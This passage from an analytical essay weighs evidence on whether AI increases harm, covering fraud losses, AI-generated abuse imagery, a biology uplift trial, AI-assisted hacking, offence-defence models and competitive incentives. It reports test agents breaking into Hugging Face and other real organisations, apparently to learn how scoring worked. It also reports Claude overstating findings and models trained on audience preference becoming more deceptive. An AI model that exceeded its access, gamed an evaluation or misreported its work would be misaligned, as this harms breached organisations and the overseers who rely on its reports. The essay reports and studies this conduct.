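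| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

The two largest percentage rises in losses came in 2021 and 2022. If AI had been the main cause of the growth, losses should have grown faster in later years, but in percentage terms they grew more slowly. In dollars, growth increased slightly, from about $3.1 billion a year up to 2022 to $3.5 billion a year afterwards, without adjusting for inflation. AI may still have kept losses growing when growth would otherwise have slowed, but the table cannot show whether it did.

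Causes of harm other than AI are easier to identify. Fake cryptocurrency investments cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud. The FBI attributes these schemes largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force victims of human trafficking to write to the targets. Forced labour lets these organisations hold thousands of conversations without AI, although AI would let them hold more, and in better English.

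Investment fraud also accounts for most of the AI-related losses, at $632 million. The average loss in investment fraud complaints that mention AI was about $145,000, compared with about $118,500 for investment fraud as a whole. AI may make these frauds more convincing, or people who lose more money may investigate more carefully and so be more likely to mention AI.

### How much goes unreported?

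The FBI's count depends on victims noticing that the offender used AI, and many cannot, because they have no way of knowing who or what wrote a well-written message. Cloned voices are easier to recognise afterwards, when the victim learns that the grandchild never called, but the FBI recorded only a little over $5 million in losses from calls of this kind. Many victims also tell nobody, out of shame or because they don't expect to get their money back. Companies that do report an attack sometimes leave out their losses, and the FBI recorded no losses for the year's 16 AI-related ransomware complaints.

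Many victims of investment fraud probably do not realise how far AI was involved. The FBI infers this from the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses, but the gap is poor evidence because it would be just as wide if most of these frauds involved no AI. To estimate how often AI use goes unreported, investigators would have to examine a random sample of cases, using seized computers or the offenders' own accounts, and count how many involved AI that the complaint never mentioned.

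Some errors inflate the count instead. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the 22,364 complaints as containing references to AI. A victim who put money into a bogus AI company could easily mention AI even if the fraudster had used only a telephone.

Under-reporting would have to be severe to change the conclusion about the year's rise. AI-assisted losses would equal the whole $4.3 billion rise only if they were nearly five times the recorded figure, or about a fifth of all losses. That is quite possible, but the same criminals would have stolen some of that money without AI. The FBI's figure for AI-assisted losses is also likely to grow in the next few years regardless of what criminals do, because the public is learning to suspect AI.

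### Images of child abuse

AI's causal role is clearer when somebody uses an image generator to make sexual images of children, because those particular images would not exist without it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The IWF's total for 2024 and 2025 together was 15,036, which implies 7,007 in 2024 and a rise of about 15 per cent.

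The number of videos rose far more steeply, from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting the videos from both totals shows that still images fell by about a third, from 6,994 in 2024 to 4,586 in 2025. The IWF's analysts believe that offenders may have moved from making stills to making videos, as several openly available video generators came out during 2025. The overall count rose only moderately, but the material became worse, with the IWF placing 65 per cent of the videos in the most severe category in British law.

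A third measure, the number of reports containing realistic AI imagery, rose by 154 per cent, from 193 to 491, but each report led to fewer images on average than in 2024. Someone quoting the same organisation's figures for the same year could therefore cite an increase of 15 per cent, 154 per cent or more than 260-fold, depending on the measure.

The IWF warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. If analysts spend more time on sites that host AI videos, they will find more of them, even if offenders are not making more. The count covers an unknown share of the material in circulation, so it cannot be used to determine the total.

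AI-generated sexual abuse images of children are the best available evidence that AI has already increased one kind of harm, although nobody can say by how much. The images often use the faces or bodies of real children, some of them victims of earlier abuse, and this harms those children even if no one physically abuses them again. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), such material also feeds sexual interest in children and makes physical abuse more likely. The IWF still finds so much photographic material that AI-made images are a comparatively small proportion of the total, which suggests that they are not replacing photographs of new abuse on a large scale.

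### A biology laboratory full of beginners

Crime figures can't show whether AI is making a catastrophe more likely, for the reasons given earlier about rare events. But researchers can directly measure how much AI improves people's ability to do dangerous things, and in the summer of 2025 Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this for one of the most worrying skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes their randomised trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

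Half the participants, 77 people chosen at random, could use the internet and the best large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were taught only safety and, in a short course, how to use language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

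The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial found no sign that AI helped people complete all three tasks.

The trial also couldn't rule out a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances of success by about three quarters or making them more than two and a half times as good. The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

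The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of the steps were reached by a higher proportion of the AI group than of the other group. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

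How participants used the AI helps explain why it made so little difference. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and beginners lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone do the work teaches some things that text does not. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Over the weeks, those who had AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

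This is real evidence against the view that a chatbot had already turned beginners into capable virologists by mid-2025, and it fits the argument that Aum Shinrikyo's failures came from a lack of practice. But a 40 per cent rise in the chance of success would matter to someone worried about rare attacks. In the model of many hands, it would raise *q* by the same proportion for any motivated beginner whose success depends on such a task. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might be the hardest parts for a real attacker. It tested only beginners, and AI could help a trained biologist more, because a biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

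The models have changed a great deal since the trial. Most of those used in it came out in the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced systems. No comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared, so nobody knows whether the later models' better answers help beginners to finish or whether a lack of manual skill still stops them.

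### Spies and simulated networks

The evidence that AI makes people more capable of harm is stronger for hacking, which requires no laboratory skills. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which broke into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

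States already spied on companies and on one another, and a well-funded intelligence service could have attacked the same thirty targets with human staff. Using AI saved labour. If AI really does 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and if staff time is the only limit, the same number of people can run five to ten times as many operations. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so its operators had to check the results. This partly supports the prediction by Murray and colleagues' simulated experts that current AI would mislead skilled spies, though the errors evidently did not deter these spies.

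The estimate comes from Anthropic, whose product the spies used, and outsiders have not been able to check it. Anthropic can see what people do with its own models, but not how the same group would have fared without them or what others do with openly available models running on their own computers. One disclosed campaign shows that such attacks happen, but it is very little evidence of how common they are.

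Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give a better idea of how quickly AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing. Its researchers built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert two or three working days. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, reports that a model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while one from February 2026 completed 9.8 with the same amount of computing power. A month later the Institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

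The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-protected company would be, because nobody was defending it and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests also measured what AI can do alone, rather than how much it helps a person (uplift). An expert who could already carry out the attack mainly saves time, while an untrained person might gain the whole ability if the developer's safeguards fail or an equally capable model is available without them. So the largest uplift in this field probably goes to people with few skills, but the Institute's tests did not measure that directly.

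### Attacks that no person ordered

This section leaves out some of the most widely reported break-ins of 2026 because AI systems carried them out during tests, without anyone using AI to harm others. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

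No malicious actor was behind these attacks. The companies may have been careless, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face, and the agents would not have done so if they had followed their instructions. In the espionage campaign, by contrast, Claude was doing what its users wanted. More obedient AI would have prevented the first kind of attack and made the second more effective. A count of "AI cyberattacks" that includes both therefore overstates how much harm people are doing with AI, and would mislead a government deciding whether to spend money on better control of AI systems or on catching criminals.

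The breaches are relevant to the harm claim in one respect, because AI got into real organisations with little human help. The Institute's simulation had left open whether it could. A person would need access to a similar model without its safeguards to do the same.

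## Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

The AI Security Institute ran its simulated attacks on an undefended network. Real defenders can use AI too, and a program that finds a way into a bank's computers is as useful to the bank as to a thief. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more, or when better tools make the same investment go further. They concluded that for break-ins through unknown software flaws, growth on both sides probably favours attackers at first and defenders later.

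While a defender has covered only part of what an attacker could exploit, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker use the gaps. Once the defender has covered nearly everything, few gaps are left. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because an invader can go around it, so building the second half is worth much more than building the first.

### A program with ten flaws

Suppose a program has *N* flaws, each of which would let an intruder in. The attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds and repairs *D*. Both search at random and independently. The defender misses (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so on average *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws the attacker found still work. The table shows the results for ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

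| Flaws each side finds | Chance that only the attacker has a given flaw | Working flaws the attacker can expect | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 21% | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 25% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 21% | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 9% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the expected number of flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero. But an attacker who needs only one way in will probably have one until both sides have found nearly every flaw. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker has no way in only if both find the same five, a 1 in 252 chance. Even if each side finds nine, the attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of a way in.

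A defender therefore gains more by searching harder than the attacker than by improving at the same pace. If the defender has repaired nine flaws and the attacker has found three, the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of having found one that still works.

If both sides use the same AI, their searches may not be independent, and they may find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this overlap favours the defender, because the attacker then mostly finds flaws that the defender has already repaired. Linux shows signs of such overlap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, its founder, Linus Torvalds, complained in May 2026 that the project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. But overlap protects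 only defenders who repair flaws quickly. If a repair takes a year, an attacker with the same tool will find the flaw while it is still open.

### When the defender never catches up

In the model, nobody adds flaws during the search, but software companies release new code all the time. Suppose developers add 20 flaws a year, and each year the defender repairs a fraction *f* of all the flaws present. The number left after each year's repairs settles at 20(1 − *f*)/*f*. A defender who repairs half of them each year is left with 20, and one who repairs 90 per cent is left with about two. If AI lets developers write twice as much code of the same quality, both figures double. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

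In some contests, growth on both sides always favours the attacker. If a warship fires one interceptor at each approaching missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, then on average two missiles in 10 get through, or 20 in 100. The ship could prevent this only by filling the air around it with interceptors, which would probably hit one another.

Fraud may be more like missiles than like flaws in software, because each message is a new attempt and people cannot be permanently fixed the way software flaws can. If filters and common sense stop 99.9 per cent of fraudulent messages, a thousand messages produce one victim and a million produce a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result does not cover this kind of fraud, where AI is already helping criminals, or attacks with pathogens, which cause most of the worry about catastrophe. They left both to future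 work.

Speed also matters once an intruder is inside a network. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who must get through several layers of defence before anyone notices. In this model, a small change in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders break through, affects the risk as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. It is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. But defenders can slow everything down, for example by requiring a person to approve large transfers, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

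### Can AI do the repairs?

The US military's research agency, DARPA, used its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025, to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse). According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws (77 per cent) and repaired 43 (61 per cent). A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

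DARPA has also published higher figures for the same final, 86 per cent found and 68 per cent repaired. The difference seems to come from the number of challenges counted. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, published by ARPA-H, the government health agency that helped fund the contest, also gives 54 flaws found and 43 repaired, but out of 63 challenges, which produces the higher percentages.

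These totals combine the work of seven teams, so a defender with only one of the systems would have done worse. An attacker with all seven would have known of the 11 flaws the teams found but failed to repair. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. CyberScoop reports that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C, an older language used for much of the software that operating systems and networks depend on.

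### Organisations that repair slowly

A repair in the contest counted as soon as it worked, but real organisations also have to install it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, a health research official says the healthcare sector takes 491 days on average to patch its software, so an AI that writes the patch in 45 minutes instead of two weeks would hardly shorten the delay.

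*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that most companies are in a similar position. It calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey it cites, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

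Small firms have often been safe because they were not worth attacking. Suppose a break-in at one has a 10 per cent chance of earning a criminal £5,000, so that an attempt is worth £500 on average. If it takes £2,000 of a skilled person's time, the criminal can expect to lose money. If AI cuts the cost to £100, the attack becomes profitable, and so do attacks on thousands of similar firms. Better defences might help, but even if they halved the chance of success, an attempt would still be worth £250, more than the £100 it costs. The number of attacks could therefore rise a great deal even if each one became less likely to succeed.

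Small firms rent their email and storage from companies like Google, which defend these services well. Murphy and Stone accept that some of this protection reaches customers, but point out that many firms also run software of their own that no large company looks after. They expect these firms to spend more on security, but mostly after attacks have done substantial damage.

Their argument is a prediction, and the survey found weaknesses rather than actual attacks. Criminals still need to collect and launder the money, which AI may not make much cheaper, and police catch some of them. But the economic logic is sound, and it holds even if AI gives attackers no technical advantage. AI could make a careful company safer and a careless one less safe, even if both use the same software.

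### Giving defenders a head start

If a head start helps defenders, developers could give them the best AI first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would do this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed the Institute's simulated attack. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and did not release it publicly.

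The well-staffed partners benefited quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, but results there came much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

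| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. The backlog may be smaller than it appears, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Both companies have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells the model and VulnCheck sells information about flaws. Neither company's figures show how many users have installed the patches.

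The main obstacle is a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws that AI finds. By November Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94 per cent of these to be real, but Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. Maintainers can be much stricter. Anthropic began sending unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them, and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Some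 maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In the arithmetic above, *D* is the number of flaws the defender has repaired, because finding a flaw does not by itself reduce the attacker's chances. Suppose both sides find nine flaws out of ten, but the defender has repaired only one. The attacker can then expect to hold 8.1 working flaws, compared with 0.9 if the defender had repaired all nine. AI that speeds up searching more than repairing could therefore favour attackers even if defenders had the better AI.

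Attackers do not seem to have used many of these flaws so far. VulnCheck attributes 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that anyone has exploited, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number exploited would also be low if Glasswing had worked, and most of the findings are still secret, so this number cannot show how many break-ins Glasswing prevented.

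### How long does a head start last?

A head start helps only defenders who can finish their repairs before attackers get equally good AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, have recently trailed the best closed models by roughly four months. A four-month lead from the launch of Glasswing would have ended in early August. By November, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the reported flaws. A hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch would need a head start of about 16 months.

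The four-month estimate is for general ability, and the lag for hacking may be longer. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Even that delay would leave the slowest defenders exposed. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme that month, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Widening access would help more of them, but would also make it more likely that a malicious actor gets access.

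When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted particular abilities instead of the whole model. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen this access through a programme called Daybreak. The company does not seem to have published patch counts, so we can't yet tell whether its approach gets more flaws repaired than Anthropic's.

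Restricted release has probably made some important software safer, and Firefox is the clearest example. It is much less likely to protect organisations that were slow to install patches even before AI began finding more flaws. It can temporarily increase their risk, because attackers can learn from a published patch what was wrong with the old version and use AI to help work out how to exploit it.

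### Why biology is harder to defend

Software is a favourable case for defenders because a fix costs almost nothing to copy. Defending against disease usually requires making something physical. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took much longer, and Western regulators did not authorise any COVID-19 vaccine until December. Better AI for designing vaccines would have saved very little time. Attackers also have to make something physical, but only once, because a pathogen copies itself, while defenders may have to deliver billions of doses.

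Biology also has no equivalent of a program's fixed list of flaws. Nobody can list every pathogen that might infect people, or immunise everyone against all of them in advance. Defenders may therefore never cover every threat, at least with vaccines.

Having the better AI may not help defenders much either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that a very capable protein-prediction model, for example, may still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. It also points out that if AI in a field approaches the limit of what is possible, those who got there first lose their lead.

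The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, also leans cautiously towards the view that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity. It cites one study suggesting that they currently do, and says that AI may increase this advantage. One study is weak evidence for a judgement about a whole field, and the report leaves open how to shift the balance. The physical reasons for expecting defence to be slower are more convincing than this study, though they do not show how large the attackers' advantage is.

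### Building defences on purpose

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include more secure software and cleaner indoor air. Ventilation and air filters would avoid much of the difficulty with vaccines, because they work against airborne diseases nobody has identified yet. Buterin also argues that where defence is easy, people can stay safe without giving a central authority much power over them. This makes d/acc an alternative to the surveillance that Bostrom thinks the worst inventions would require.

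The proposal doesn't depend on which side has the advantage today. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) notes that people use "offence–defence balance" to mean several things, including cost, damage and the incentive to attack. He thinks asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal in either case is to push it further towards defence.

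Many defensive tools can also be used to attack. Mythos Preview can find software flaws for attackers as well as defenders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up offence. Air filters, automatic updates and programming languages that rule out common errors carry much less of this risk, so they are better candidates for early funding than a more powerful tool for finding flaws. None of these defences would help if someone discovered a simple way to cause a catastrophe that no defence could stop.

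Society can also adapt without new technology. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread, by making harmful uses less likely, stopping them from succeeding or repairing the damage afterwards. For example, a bank could hold the first payment to any new account for a day, which would give customers time to discover that a cloned voice had deceived them, even if nobody can tell the clone from the real voice. The hold would delay some urgent, honest payments, but it would protect customers who know nothing about AI.

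That last feature matters because some organisations are much better defended than others. Measures that each organisation must buy, understand and maintain will mostly help those that are already careful, while an update that installs itself or a rule that applies to every bank also reaches the careless. Somebody still has to pay for the shared parts, and many of those who benefit now don't. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers, though some of the world's richest companies use their code. Each company would gain if the others paid for more maintainers, as with the ten countries and their disease network.

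## Does AI strengthen short-term incentives?

Companies that leave one or two volunteers to maintain critical software are following a short-term incentive. A new product earns them money this year, while the harm from neglected code comes later and falls mostly on other people. Such incentives are much older than AI, so anyone who claims that AI would weaken cooperation needs a reason to think AI strengthens them.

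The best-known argument that AI strengthens short-term incentives comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used the name of Moloch, an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children, for whatever keeps people in multipolar traps. In these traps, people compete for one thing, such as profit, and somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else that they value. The others have to do the same or lose, and everyone ends up in much the same relative position as before, but worse off.

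Alexander gives the example of an Ethiopian coffee plantation that cannot let quality fall too far, because Americans would stop buying, or treat its workers too badly, because they would leave. But suppose the owner finds a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers sick without their knowing why. Any plantation that refuses to use it will lose business to those that do. Or suppose a new robot can pick coffee, so the owner no longer has to keep workers content. In either case, the owner is no greedier than before, but can now succeed without serving the customers or workers whom competition used to protect. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have so far kept this kind of competition from doing more harm. He expects technology to weaken the first three. It could strengthen coordination, for instance by making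 agreements easier to monitor.

Schmachtenberger and Boeree (2023), in *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism*, apply the idea to recent AI, which they expect to increase the pressure on an economy whose incentives are already poor. Schmachtenberger helped found the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of catastrophic risks, and Boeree is a former professional poker player. A few weeks later, Schmachtenberger explained the mechanism at more length to the educator Nate Hagens in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023). They discuss an organisation that fights hunger and whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides increase that number, but they can also damage soil and kill pollinators. As the organisation gets better at the goal it measures, it can do more harm to everything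 the measure leaves out, even if nobody in it is malicious. AI could add to this harm because it helps people pursue goals of many kinds more effectively.

Refusing to use the technology may not help. Schmachtenberger argues that a technology that gives a competitive advantage becomes obligatory. In his example, peoples who did not want to castrate and whip animals to pull a plough had smaller harvests and populations than their neighbours, and lost to them in conflicts.

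AI could make harmful competition worse, but it also helps people whose job is to limit the damage. A river authority, for example, can use the same tools as the factories it inspects. Whether cooperation becomes harder depends on how much AI increases the reward for breaking an agreement, compared with how much it increases the reward for keeping it and the chance of getting caught.

### The price of breaking an agreement

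Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies have agreed to spend part of their budgets on safety tests, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. If both keep it, each earns *R*, the reward for cooperation. If one secretly skips the tests while the other pays for them, the cheat earns *T*, the temptation. If both skip them, each earns *P*, the punishment. *T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. The weight on the future, *δ*, is how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. A company with a *δ* of 0.8 values £100 next year the same as £80 today.

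Suppose each company keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then never cooperates again. Keeping it for ever is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it brings *T* once and *P* in every later year, which adds up to *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in the first year. The bottom is that gain plus *R* − *P*, the amount the cheat loses in each later year.

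| Situation | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest *δ* at which cooperation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AI raises the prize for cheating | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| AI triples every payoff | 15 | 9 | 3 | 0.50 |
| AI raises the prize and makes a free-for-all disastrous | 9 | 3 | −5 | 0.43 |

A company with a *δ* of 0.6 would keep the agreement in the first row and break it in the second, even though it is just as patient, which is exactly what the pessimists argue. But if AI makes everything more productive in the same proportion, the threshold does not move, so large profits from AI do not by themselves show that short-term incentives have grown stronger. And if AI makes the outcome much worse when everyone cheats, cooperation can become easier even though the reward for cheating has risen.

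AI could also change *δ*, which includes the chance that the two companies will still be competing next year. If a company values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the competition will continue, its *δ* is 0.54. A widespread belief that one developer is about to win for good would therefore weaken agreements, whether or not it is true.

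Faster detection has the opposite effect. If the payoffs arrive steadily through the year and cheating takes *k* years to come to light, a cheat earns *T* until detected and *P* afterwards. Cooperation can then last if *δ*^*k* is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With the larger prize of 9, the lowest workable *δ* is about 0.87 if detection takes two years, 0.75 if it takes one, and 0.56 if it takes six months. Detection within about five months would bring it back to 0.5, cancelling the effect of the larger prize. The formula assumes there are no false alarms, since a single mistaken accusation would end this agreement permanently. It also shows only that cooperation can last, because two companies that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

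The blog Nintil objects that Alexander assumes completely selfish people, and that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. In the game above, this makes little difference. If each company gives 5 per cent of the weight to the other's payoff, and the victim of cheating earns nothing, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.47 before AI and from 0.75 to 0.74 after it. Slight generosity matters much more when the benefits reach many people. In the disease network described earlier, each payment of £6 million was worth £1 million to every country. If a country valued each other country's gain at a twentieth of its own, it would still refuse to pay in a network of ten countries but would pay in one with more than 101.

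### Training AI to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition can make AI less honest. They had two small open-weight language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about the news. The models had to base each message on a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. A larger model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message.

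The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50 per cent the trained model scored against the same model without the training. A score of 50 per cent would mean the two were equally persuasive. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were deceptive.

| Job and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
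| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one case the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description mentioned no material. In another it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that populist campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became more common in both models.

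Their headline figures are more dramatic because they give deception as a relative increase. They report a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The 14 per cent increase is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales increased deception by only 5.7 per cent, while the run that gained 4.9 points in elections increased disinformation by 26.2 per cent.

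The study's main weakness is its simulated audiences. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, the models still became more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The findings on false news and false campaign claims therefore depend heavily on how the researchers describe the audience.

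They also tested one set of sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. But these people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. None of them bought a product and found that its description was false. Real customers return goods, write reviews and shop elsewhere next time, and El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims. In terms of the repeated game, the experiment has no second year, so *δ* is zero and honesty has no reward. The experiment shows how competition affects AI when nobody can punish a lie, but it does not compare AI with human copywriters paid by results, who might learn to exaggerate just as quickly.

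Rules can also reduce the temptation. El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material through the company's service, which rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media material.

### A race between developers

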